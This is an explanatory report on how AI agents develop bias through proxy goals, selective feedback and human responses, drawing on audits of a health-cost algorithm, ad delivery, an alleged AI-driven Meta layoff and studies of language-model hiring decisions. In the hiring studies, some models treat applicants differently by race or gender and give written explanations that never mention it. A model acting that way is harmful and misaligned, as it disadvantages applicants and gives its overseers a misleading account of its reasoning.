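# How AI agents become biased through their goals, feedback loops and human responses

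## Agents, bias and the three routes to a biased outcome

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal through a series of decisions or actions and may adjust to the results. Its makers set this goal, either as a number to maximise or as an instruction in words. An agent can come to treat groups of people unequally, for instance by recommending men for a job more often than equally able women. A common explanation is that the agent learned from text or records (its training data) that carry the prejudices of the people who produced them. An agent can also become biased for reasons outside its training data. Its goal may reward the wrong thing, its decisions may shape the evidence it learns from, or people may respond to it in biased ways.

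*Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems that plan, decide and adapt with little or no human input, as distinct from older agents that follow fixed instructions. The broader definition above covers both, because a simple program that re-ranks applicants every week can go wrong in much the same ways as a language model with access to a company's files. The paper also argues that an agent's behaviour depends on both its design and the social setting in which it works. If so, inspecting the software alone will miss part of the problem.

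For example, a logistics company might use a hiring agent to screen applicants for forklift jobs. The agent's goal is to raise the share of new employees who are still with the company after six months. It is built on a language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text to predict words. The agent reads each application, decides whom to recommend for interview and sends a recruiter the list. The recruiter can follow or override each recommendation. Months later, the agent receives the results and adjusts how it scores applicants.

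### Measuring a difference between groups

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. Suppose 200 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and the agent recommends 60 from A and 18 from B. The selection rates are 30% and 18%. The adverse impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, which for group B is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6.

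The usual US standard for this number is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines as codified (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. According to the National Law Review (2026), the guidelines' term "selection procedure" is broad enough to cover AI screening tools.

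The threshold is rough, and the guidelines allow for that. With 300 applicants, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one above about one time in 40. If group A had only 20 applicants and group B had 10, with 6 and 2 recommendations, the ratio would be 0.67, but a single extra recommendation in group B would raise it to 1. Large pools create the opposite problem. If each group has 10,000 applicants, rates of 30% and 27% give a ratio of 0.9, which seems acceptable, yet chance would almost never produce that gap. A difference this small can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

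When the whole process shows adverse impact, the guidelines call for evaluating each component separately. Suppose the recruiter interviews 54 of the 60 people the agent recommended from group A, and 9 of the 18 from group B. The recruiter's ratio is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. The ratios of successive stages multiply, so combining this with the agent's ratio of 0.6 gives 0.6 × 0.56, or about 0.33, for the whole process. Someone who looked only at the final interview list would see a severe disparity but could not tell that the agent and the recruiter had contributed about equally to it.

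### Why a difference does not prove discrimination

The ratio of 0.6 could have an innocent explanation. Perhaps a recruitment drive brought in 40 people from group B who lack the forklift licence the job requires, while everyone in group A has one. The agent then recommended 18 of the 60 qualified applicants from group B, or 30%, the same rate as for group A. The guidelines make an exception for such unusual applicant pools. Equal rates can also be misleading, because if group B's applicants were better qualified on average, the agent might be holding them to a stricter standard even at a ratio of 1.

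The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, lays out the three steps US law uses to decide whether a disparity is unlawful. The person who complains must show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. The employer can respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The complaint can still succeed if the employer refuses an equally effective alternative that would reduce the disparity. The opinion quotes the Supreme Court's worry that employers might otherwise be held liable for a "myriad of innocent causes" of imbalance.

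People disagree sharply about how to treat a disparity that remains after innocent causes are ruled out. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a neutral-looking job requirement could break the law even without intent to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the contested view that a disparity should create liability only where it points strongly to intentional discrimination, and argues that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they ignore likely intent. The commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026), but liability for disparate impact remains in the statute.

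The ratio is still useful as a diagnostic tool, because a low ratio gives an investigator a reason to look for a cause. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) describes a similar role for the workforce statistics that the commission used to collect, which were usually not enough to prove discrimination but were often among the first things investigators looked at.

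### Older and newer senses of "emergent"

*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, set out the standard classification of bias, and *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, by Friedman, Brok and colleagues (1996), summarizes it. Under their definition, a system is biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly, which excludes isolated injustices and consistent errors that harm nobody unfairly.

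They classify bias by its origin. Pre-existing bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that existed before the software, and a designer can introduce it without meaning any harm. Technical bias comes from design decisions, such as trying to express a human quality as a number. Their example is a voting system whose physical layout and long written directions made it hard for less-educated voters to use. Emergent bias appears only once real people use the system, typically because the users, their values or the state of knowledge have changed since the design. For example, educational software that rewards competitive play can disadvantage students whose culture favours cooperation.

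In that last case, the software stays the same while the world around it changes. A learning agent can change even when its users and the values around it stay the same, and recent writers have widened the word "emergent" to cover this. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) applies it to biases that language models develop toward unfamiliar groups during a selection task. From here on, emergent bias means unequal treatment that arises from an agent's goal, its use or its own experience, and inherited bias means unequal treatment that the agent learned from its training data.

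The old and new terms only partly match. Friedman and Nissenbaum would probably call a goal that rewards the wrong number technical bias, since a careful reviewer could find it before launch, but it is emergent bias in the wider sense. A manager's prejudice that enters the agent's instructions is pre-existing bias in their terms, but it is not inherited, because it did not come from training data. The wider sense is less tidy, but it is useful to someone who has to repair an agent, because it separates biases that better training data might fix from those it cannot.

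### Three routes in the hiring agent

The logistics company wants good forklift drivers, but it chose six-month retention as the agent's goal because retention is easy to count. Retention is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the company really wants. Suppose people in group B drive as well as anyone, but many live across town and some resign because the last bus home leaves before the late shift ends. An agent with accurate records and no information about group membership will still learn to prefer applicants who live nearby, and group B's selection rate will fall. Improving the records would not help, because the agent is doing what its goal rewards.

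Even with a better goal, the agent can become biased through its own decisions. It finds out how someone performs only if the company hires that person, a condition researchers call selective feedback. Suppose 80% of hires from either group turn out well. The chance that at least two of the first three hires from group B turn out badly is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%. If that happens, the agent may mark down similar applicants, recommend fewer of them, and so never get the results that would correct its estimate. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which an agent's decisions change the data or the people that shape its later decisions. The same results would hardly change the estimate for a group with a hundred earlier hires.

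The recruiter can introduce bias as well. A recruiter might accept nearly every applicant the agent recommends from group A but reject a third of those it recommends from group B. If the agent counts each rejection as its own mistake, it learns the recruiter's preference as though it were a fact about the applicants. The agent can also influence the recruiter. Marin-Llobet and colleagues point to hiring experiments in which people who worked with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was extreme. A company that relies on human review to catch the agent's errors may get much less protection than it expects.

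### How much the training data explains

None of this shows how much bias the language model had before the company switched it on. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests on more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developers save at successive points in training. The tests compared pairs of sentences that differ in a stereotyped term, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent, and recorded which sentence the model rated as more probable. A score of 50% means no overall lean toward the stereotype.

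The lean appeared early in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Scores rose most steeply during roughly the first 6.8% of pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. They then stayed fairly level, including through post-training, when developers tune the model to follow instructions and suit human preferences. The model also tended to favour a stereotype more strongly when the stereotype's words occurred together unusually often in the training data. That link was absent before training began and present by step 2,000.

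Yahia and colleagues then studied the internal activity of several models. They scrambled the word that named the group, which disrupted the stereotyped preference, and then restored parts of the activity to see which brought the preference back. In the finished model, activity taken from the version before post-training restored the preference about as well as the finished model's own activity did. So post-training seems to have left the underlying association largely in place. The researchers conclude that effective correction has to happen during pre-training.

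Their own results make that advice hard to follow. They compared models trained on 25 different mixtures of pre-training data. Removing Reddit text brought gender scores closer to neutral on both main benchmarks, but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two. Ten models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training, had overall scores within about 4 percentage points of each other on one benchmark, but their scores for bias about physical appearance varied by more than 19 points. Evidently the data mixture does not determine every bias, even in pre-training. The study also covers no model above 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards.

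In a July 2026 commentary on earlier experiments, a few of them their own, Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that cleaner data is unlikely to be enough. Steven Lehr, one of the three authors, owns equity in a company that works on removing bias from machine learning, though they state that the company does not expect to profit from the article. Their first claim is that models exaggerate the biases in their training data. This may well be true, but those biases would still start in the data. Their second claim, that models add new biases, is a more serious challenge to relying on cleaner data. Their best evidence for it is the selection tasks with unfamiliar groups, where the experimenters controlled the candidates' actual quality, so neither an old prejudice nor a real difference could explain the result. They also cite a preference for machine-written text over human text, but can say only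 that training data is an unlikely source of it.

These findings are compatible. Yahia and colleagues measured associations in models while developers were still training them. They did not have the checkpoints choose among applicants, receive feedback on the hires or report to a recruiter. Stable scores in post-training therefore do not rule out a bias that forms later, during a hiring task. They also do not contradict the commentary's further claim that many biases have grown from one generation of models to the next, because that claim is about differences between models, while the checkpoint study followed each model through its own training.

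Sentence tests may also miss bias in decisions. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite research in which models described African Americans positively when asked directly, yet were more likely to assign speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs when dialect was the only cue. A hiring agent built on such a model could have the same bias and still do well on a test that asks about groups by name.

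One agent's emergent bias can become another's inherited bias if recruiters follow the first agent and the company's hiring records later help train a new model. The distinction is clearer within a single deployment. Suppose group B's adverse impact ratio is 0.85 in the first week and 0.6 six months later, with the same underlying language model and a similar mix of applicants. Training data might explain the initial 0.85, but it is unlikely to explain the later fall on its own. To find out what caused the fall, an investigator has to change one possible cause at a time.

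## Checking what the agent's goal rewards

It makes sense to check the goal first, because an investigator needs little more than its definition and a sample of records. An agent's target is the quantity it predicts or tries to maximize. If the target is wrong, making the agent more accurate can make the outcome less fair.

### Perfect prediction, unequal selection

Suppose a health service has two equally large groups of patients, A and B. In both, need for care is spread evenly from 0 to 100, with 1% of the group in each one-point band. The service wants to give extra help to the patients with the greatest need, but its records contain costs rather than need. In group A, cost equals need. Patients in group B get less treatment for the same illness, so their cost is 0.8 times their need. An agent predicts every patient's cost without error and selects everyone whose cost exceeds 60.

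In group A, that means everyone with a need above 60, or 40% of the group. In group B, cost exceeds 60 only if need exceeds 60 / 0.8 = 75, which is true of 25% of the group. The adverse impact ratio is 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625. Patients in group B with needs between 60 and 75 get no help, while equally ill patients in group A get help.

A better model would not fix this, because the predictions are already perfect. The agent never used group membership, so hiding it would not help either. Checking whether the proxy rises and falls with the real aim would also miss the problem, because the correlation between cost and need across the two groups together is 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

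The size of the disparity depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of t, the selection rates are 1 − t/100 for group A and 1 − t/80 for group B. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's is 0.94 at a cut-off of 20 and drops below 0.8 once the cut-off passes about 44. At 80, nobody in group B qualifies. An audit should therefore use the cut-off that the agent will apply, because a target that looks acceptable when places are plentiful can produce a large disparity when they are scarce.

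If the service could select on need itself, it would not have to spend more. The agent gives places to 32.5% of all patients. Giving the same number of places to the neediest patients would move the cut-off to a need of 67.5 and select 32.5% of each group. Some patients in group A would lose their places, but they all have less need than any patient in group B who would gain one.

### Costs that understate illness

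Many US health systems used a target of this kind. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) examined a commercial program that helped choose patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored roughly 200 million Americans a year. The program used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs for the next. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the extra support and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

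The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They also had the program's inputs, target and scores, which outsiders rarely get to see. This let them compare Black and White patients with the same score, first on cost and then on health.

The program looked fair when judged by cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same scores. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney results.

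The two results are consistent because Black patients cost about $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. The researchers suggest other reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, they conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

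An adverse impact ratio would have wrongly made White patients seem to be at a disadvantage. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so their selection rate was about 1.6 times that of White patients. The ratio for White patients was therefore about 0.63, which fails the four-fifths rule. The bias shows up only when comparing how ill patients with the same score were, because Black patients in the sample were sicker on average.

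To estimate the effect of the bias, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure is best read as an upper limit, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year the program was meant to predict.

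In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new predictors that differed only in their targets. They used two-thirds of the data for training and the remaining third for testing. For the 3% of patients each predictor ranked highest, the table shows their share of all costs and illnesses and how many of them were Black.

| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in top 3% |
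|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share. The new predictor was worse at finding expensive patients, but it found almost as much avoidable cost as the old one. The support programme worked mainly by preventing emergencies, so the hospital would have lost little of the benefit it wanted. Predicting avoidable costs, which are still a measure of money, raised the Black share by more than half as much as predicting chronic conditions did.

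Doctors' judgement had much less effect. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, barely more than the 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Picking the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions within the same bands would have made the share 26.9%.

Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the same patients, inputs and training method but tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers described this as a first step and planned to bring the improvements into a later version.

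### Costs that have nothing to do with suitability

A goal can also skew decisions by taking into account a price that differs between groups. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found this in a field test published in 2019, in which they ran an online advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 191 countries. They set it to reach men and women alike, but considerably more men saw it. Women who saw it were no less likely to click than men, so lack of interest could not explain the difference.

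Their explanation is that advertisers compete for people's attention in auctions, and many will pay extra to reach young women, who are valuable customers. A system that tries to deliver an advertisement as cheaply as possible will therefore show it to more men. Suppose a view costs 1 cent for a man and 1.2 cents for a woman, while 1% of men and 1.1% of women click. A click then costs $1.00 from a man and about $1.09 from a woman, so the system would favour men even though women are more likely to click.

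Lambrecht and Tucker could not look inside the delivery system, so their evidence for this explanation is the prices and the failure of rival explanations. The explanation is still persuasive, and it doesn't require the advertiser or the audience to be prejudiced. A system that learns from clicks can also pick up its audience's prejudices, but the click rates here show no sign of that. The advertiser's real aim was to inform potential scientists and engineers, and what a cosmetics company will pay to reach a woman has no bearing on whether she might become one.

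### Scores that fall during an absence

Some targets count missing information as bad performance. Twenty-six Meta employees alleged something like this in a lawsuit they filed anonymously on 13 July 2026, after the company announced it would cut about 8,000 jobs. They say Meta chose people for layoffs partly by using scores that nobody can earn while on protected leave (time off, such as for illness or a birth, that the law forbids employers to punish), according to *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026). *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) lists the alleged sources of the scores, which include keystrokes, mouse activity, messages, AI-assisted performance reviews and dashboards of how much each employee used AI.

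An invented score shows how this could happen. Suppose two employees each earn 20 points for every week they work. Over 26 weeks, one works throughout and earns 520 points, while the other takes 12 weeks of leave and earns 280. If the company lays off everyone below 300, the second employee loses their job for taking leave. Dividing each total by the weeks worked would give both employees a score of 20. But the complaint also covers employees whose disability reduces their measured output, and the division would not help someone whose disability slows their typing but not the work they were hired to do.

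The plaintiffs also allege that such scores disadvantage women more, because women take more leave for pregnancy and care. Eight of the plaintiffs are women who took maternity or pregnancy-related leave, and four are men who took parental leave. These numbers cannot settle the question, because people who decide to sue are not a representative sample. Settling it would require the layoff rates of all employees who did and did not take leave, and the reasons each person was chosen for layoff.

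Meta denies the allegations and says that people, not AI, made the decisions. Linh Doan, one of its human resources directors, told the court that business leaders used neutral criteria such as job level, tenure, skills and past performance ratings, and selected nobody because of leave or disability. Even if that is right, the ratings would still need checking. Chowdhury (2026) notes in *Meta layoffs put four employees on visa at risk of leaving US* that one plaintiff alleges his rating fell after he took leave to recover from an injury. A manager who relied on such a rating could unknowingly penalize an employee for taking leave.

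On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs. He found that the case raised serious questions, but that the employees had not shown they were likely to win and that arbitration could later compensate them for lost pay and benefits. He treated four employees on work visas differently because they risked losing their right to stay in the country, and he ordered Meta to explain by 23 July why it had selected them. The layoffs could go ahead while the dispute went to private arbitration (Carrier Management, 2026). *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, a note by the law firm Manatt, reports that a preliminary injunction is still possible after more evidence on how Meta made its selections. *Lawsuit Challenges Meta’s Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, reports that the merits of the whole case remain open.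 The allegations illustrate how a target can go wrong, but so far they do not establish that Meta's did.

Outsiders will often be unable to check more than this. Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026) explains why so few such lawsuits have appeared by quoting Orrick's observation that the employees "were not in the rooms where it happened". Arbitration is confidential, so evidence from one worker's case may never reach the next worker. The plaintiffs want an independent audit of Meta's evaluation process, but in most companies only the employer has the records an audit needs.

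### How to audit a target

The logistics company's hiring agent has six-month retention as its target. To audit this target, the company should start by writing down what it wants, without naming anything it already counts. For example, it could write "drivers who move goods safely and on time" rather than "employees who stay", which only restates the metric. It helps to agree on the wording before anyone looks at the data, because people may otherwise describe the aim to suit the number they have.

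Next, the company should list what the metric leaves out and what else affects it. Retention leaves out accidents and damaged stock. It also depends on the last bus, the allocation of shifts, childcare and job offers from other firms. The company should then ask whether each item affects the groups differently. Rival job offers might draw away equal shares of both groups, which would make retention a noisier measure without biasing it. The bus mainly affects group B. Based on the advertising and Meta cases, the company should also ask whether the goal includes a price that varies by group, and whether the records show a zero where data is missing.

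An agent that can take more kinds of action needs a longer list. If the hiring agent also schedules interviews, it may learn that early-morning slots improve retention by screening out applicants who live across town and cannot get there in time. Checking only how the agent scores applications would not reveal this.

Then the company has to compare the metric with the aim in each group. It might give new hires a standard driving test in their first week and follow 100 people from each group who pass. Suppose 90 from group A and 72 from group B still work there after six months. Among people who can all do the job, group B's retention is 0.8 times group A's, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in a thousand. The test has to come early because a test at six months would miss everyone who had already left.

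The company can also run the comparison in the other direction, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, by checking whether drivers with equal scores from the agent do equally well on the test. If group B's drivers do better at every score, the agent is underrating them. The hospital had health records for patients whether or not they got extra help, but the company knows little about the applicants it turned away, so it would need to test a random selection of applicants before the agent ranks them.

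If the audit finds a gap, the company can look for a better proxy. It could use the driving test together with each driver's safety record, or keep retention but leave out resignations unrelated to the work. It should put each option through the same comparison, since a new proxy can have its own bias. A good proxy predicts the aim well and has much the same relationship to it in every group.

Keeping the old target and multiplying group B's figures by 1 / 0.8 would work exactly in the two-group example, but only because every patient in group B has the same shortfall. Real shortfalls vary, so someone in group B who lives next to the warehouse would get a correction they did not need, and someone who has to change buses twice would get too small a correction.

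The same steps apply to a goal written in words, such as "find people who will stay", but a language model may also interpret the words in ways nobody intended.

### When the real aim is hard to measure

Companies use proxies because the thing they want is hard to measure, so advice to compare the two may seem unhelpful. Obermeyer and colleagues accept part of this objection, saying that health has no single, precise measure and that costs are well recorded and easy to obtain.

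But an audit needs measurements for only a few hundred people, while the agent needs one for every applicant. A company that could never afford to give every applicant a full day's driving assessment could still give one to a sample.

The audit measure can also be imperfect, as long as its errors do not follow the same pattern as the proxy's. A count of chronic conditions can miss illnesses in patients who rarely see a doctor, because nobody may have diagnosed them. If Black patients had less access to care, the count would tend to understate their illness, and so understate the bias. The blood-pressure and laboratory results, which depended less on diagnosis, were consistent with the count. Supervisors' ratings would be a worse choice for checking a hiring agent, since a prejudiced supervisor could affect both the rating and whether the employee stays.

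If an investigator cannot get even a sample, they can calculate how large the error would have to be to matter. In the two-group example, with a cut-off of 60, the ratio falls below 0.8 once costs in group B understate need by about 12%. People who know the patients may be able to judge whether a gap of that size is plausible, even if they cannot measure it. This check is weaker than a proper audit, but it can show whether an audit is worth paying for.

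The objection is strongest where people disagree about the aim. The support programme was supposed to help those who would benefit most, and health systems assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. But extra appointments might not always help the sickest patients most. Finding out would take an experiment that gave some patients the extra support and similar patients the usual care. Until someone runs one, need is also a proxy for benefit, and the people in charge have to decide whether to ration care by it.

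## Checking how a language-model agent reads its instructions

A goal written in words needs a further check, because the agent has to fill in whatever the words leave out. Suppose the logistics company tells its hiring agent to "find the best fit for our team". Fit could mean skill with a forklift or similarity to the company's current drivers. Both readings are reasonable, but they favour different applicants.

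Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call this problem underspecification. A prompt (the text that instructs the model) is underspecified when it omits an essential requirement, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including travel advice, and left some out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met a missing requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for formatting requirements but only 22.9% for conditional ones, which apply only in some situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. The study did not cover hiring, but many hiring rules are also conditional, such as ignoring a gap in employment if the applicant was on parental leave. A company should probably state such rules in the prompt.

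### Two wordings of one task

An agent may take the missing criteria from other information the company gives it. Suppose the company attaches profiles of three successful drivers to the "best fit" instruction, and all three happen to live near the warehouse. The agent may then treat living nearby as a criterion. If the prompt also mentions that the company judges the agent by six-month retention, the agent may interpret "fit" as "likely to stay", which brings back the problem with the last bus.

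Now suppose the company writes "recommend applicants with a forklift licence, at least a year's experience and no serious accidents". Someone who lives next door and has six months' experience would fail these criteria but could do well under the "best fit" wording. Someone with four years' experience who lives across town could meet the criteria but do poorly under "best fit". Because many people in group B live across town, the "best fit" wording could lower their selection rate, as the retention goal did.

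### Sharing out work "fairly and efficiently"

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, October 2025) tested how models interpret a goal with two parts. Each of 20 language models played the mayor of a small town, handing out work to 12 smaller language models with labels such as AAA. Recipients earned a commission for each task, even if they failed it. The mayor started with a table of the recipients' test scores and saw their results after each assignment. Its instructions were to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", with no explanation of how to weigh the two.

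The researchers measured efficiency as tasks solved per unit of computing cost. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which for n recipients is

G = Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ| / (2n²x̄),

where xⱼ is the number of tasks recipient j received and x̄ is the average. It is 0 if everyone gets the same number and approaches 1 if one recipient gets everything. Fairness is 1 − G, and the overall score is fairness times efficiency. The table compares three of the models with three simple rules. (The scores do not exactly match the products of the other columns, presumably because the researchers averaged over 63 sequences of tasks.)

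| Who allocates the work | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
| GPT-5-High, the worst model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: choose among the most efficient so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

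Shi and colleagues conclude that most models put total output ahead of equality, but if that was their aim, the models did it badly. GPT-5-High shared work far less equally than the "fewest tasks" rule and was only slightly more efficient. Random choice scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. This may be partly because some models relied too much on the initial test scores. Grok 4's allocation had a correlation of 0.88 with those scores but only 0.26 with recipients' later efficiency. A hiring agent could make the same mistake by giving more weight to an impressive CV than to later results.

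Small changes to the prompt altered the balance between fairness and efficiency. In ten models, telling the mayor to be fair or risk dismissal raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by about 6. For Claude Sonnet 4, fairness rose from about 0.48 to 0.70 and efficiency fell by about a quarter. Promising that fairness would strengthen the mayor's position had a similar average effect. Gentler appeals to justice or to the team's shared values raised fairness by only 0.02 to 0.03. The researchers infer that models respond more to consequences than to moral arguments. However, the threat and the promise both included a direct order to be fair, which the gentler appeals lacked, and this clearer instruction may explain their larger effect.

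Even limiting explanations to one short sentence made most of the nine models tested share work less equally. Efficiency rose in five models and fell in four. The recipients had no race or gender, so prejudice about either can't explain any of these shifts.

### Realistic details in hiring tests

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview applicants for information-technology jobs. They used the same résumés but changed the names and pronouns to suggest different races and genders. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against discrimination.

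With simple prompts, the racial gap in interview rates was less than 2 percentage points in four openly available models. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

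Mistral accepted about 40% of applicants in the realistic test, so an 11-point gap means selection rates of roughly 45% and 34%. The adverse impact ratio for White applicants is therefore about 0.76.

The company details may have exposed a bias that was already there. The four open models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants in the simple test, which left little room for a gap between groups, but only 40% to 83% in the realistic test. Suppose applicants' scores follow a bell curve and a model adds a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of spread) to one group's scores. The gap in acceptance rates is less than 2 points if the cut-off admits 95% of the other group, and about 8 points if it admits 40%. The study did not test this explanation, and it may not account for the whole change, but the possibility is a good reason to test an agent at the level of strictness it will use.

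It seems unlikely that the models simply misread the culture descriptions as a request for diversity. When Karvonen and Marks removed the diversity-related passages from Meta's description, the gaps remained about as large. One of their four warnings also explicitly ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups, although the warnings may have drawn the models' attention to race and gender.

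Their best evidence comes from editing the models' internal activity. Using a separate set of invented scenarios, they found the direction u in which that activity differed between, for example, Black and White applicants. They also found the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction. They then replaced the activity v with

v − (v·u − b)u,

which moves every applicant to the midpoint and leaves the rest of the activity alone. This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. The models were evidently using information about race and gender, though the edit cannot show where they learned to use it that way.

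The models' written explanations would not have revealed this. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and none of the explanations mentioned either. In one example, the model accepted Tamika Williams despite the résumé's poor format, but cited the same format as a reason to reject Todd Baker.

### Selection, pay and tasks can disagree

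A model can favor a group in one decision and disadvantage it in another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave résumés that differed only in name or pronouns to seven models from 2023 and 2024. The models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men, but five of the seven offered women less pay on average. The overall pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar.

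The researchers also tried asking for reasons and adding a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion, but neither reliably reduced bias. Asking for reasons made the models stricter with everyone, cutting hiring by 15% to 26%, or by 34% to 40% if the prompt also contained the diversity statement. Their measure of bias depends on p-values, which show how confidently one can detect a difference, so it is a poor guide to the size of the remaining gaps. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models and found that asking for a rationale reduced bias in some and increased it in others.

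Changing the role the prompt assigns to the model can also change how biased its answers are. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in several versions with the same work history, education and skills. The male versions received estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average. Some of that gap came from adjectives the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When they kept the adjectives the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior human-resources expert.

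*Once Upon a Team* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, January 2026) studied both whom models select for a team and what work they assign them. Three low-cost models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek Chat and GPT-4o-mini) built software teams from real profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers told each model to choose six people from a list of ten and give each a task, but provided no criteria for choosing. They used 100 lists and repeated each one ten times per model, for 3,000 decisions.

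After adjusting for details in the profiles, the researchers found that Nigerians' odds of selection were 1.39 to 1.54 times those of Americans. (The paper's introduction describes Nigerians as disadvantaged in selection, but its results show the reverse.) However, two of the three models were less than half as likely to give selected Nigerians organizational work rather than coding as they were to give it to selected Americans. Steering different groups into different kinds of work in this way is called stratification. In all three models, people who used "they/them" had much lower odds of selection than those who used "he/him", while "she/her" lowered the odds in only one.

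The paper argues that the models followed gender stereotypes when assigning tasks, giving supportive work to women. Its tables only partly support this, because two of the models were less likely to choose clerical work over coding for women than for men. The analysis also appears to treat the ten repetitions as independent evidence even though they involve the same people, so its margins of error are probably too narrow.

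### Misreading the goal or inheriting an association

When a gap between groups changes with the wording of the instruction, the agent may have misread the goal. It might be applying a criterion nobody intended, such as living nearby, equally to all applicants. Alternatively, the wording may have triggered an association the model learned in training, so that it judges the same application differently depending on the applicant's group. A clearer instruction should correct a misreading, but an association may persist, as Karvonen and Marks's results with warnings in the prompts suggest.

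The work-allocation experiment can show only how models interpret a goal, because its recipients had no race or gender. Karvonen and Marks, Gerszberg and colleagues, and Keita and colleagues used matched résumés, which give better evidence of association because differences in qualifications cannot explain the results. This evidence is not conclusive, since a model that misread "best fit" as "make the team more diverse" would also respond to a name. Parziale and colleagues used one wording and compared different people, so their study cannot separate the model's interpretation of the goal from association, and they present their interpretations as hypotheses.

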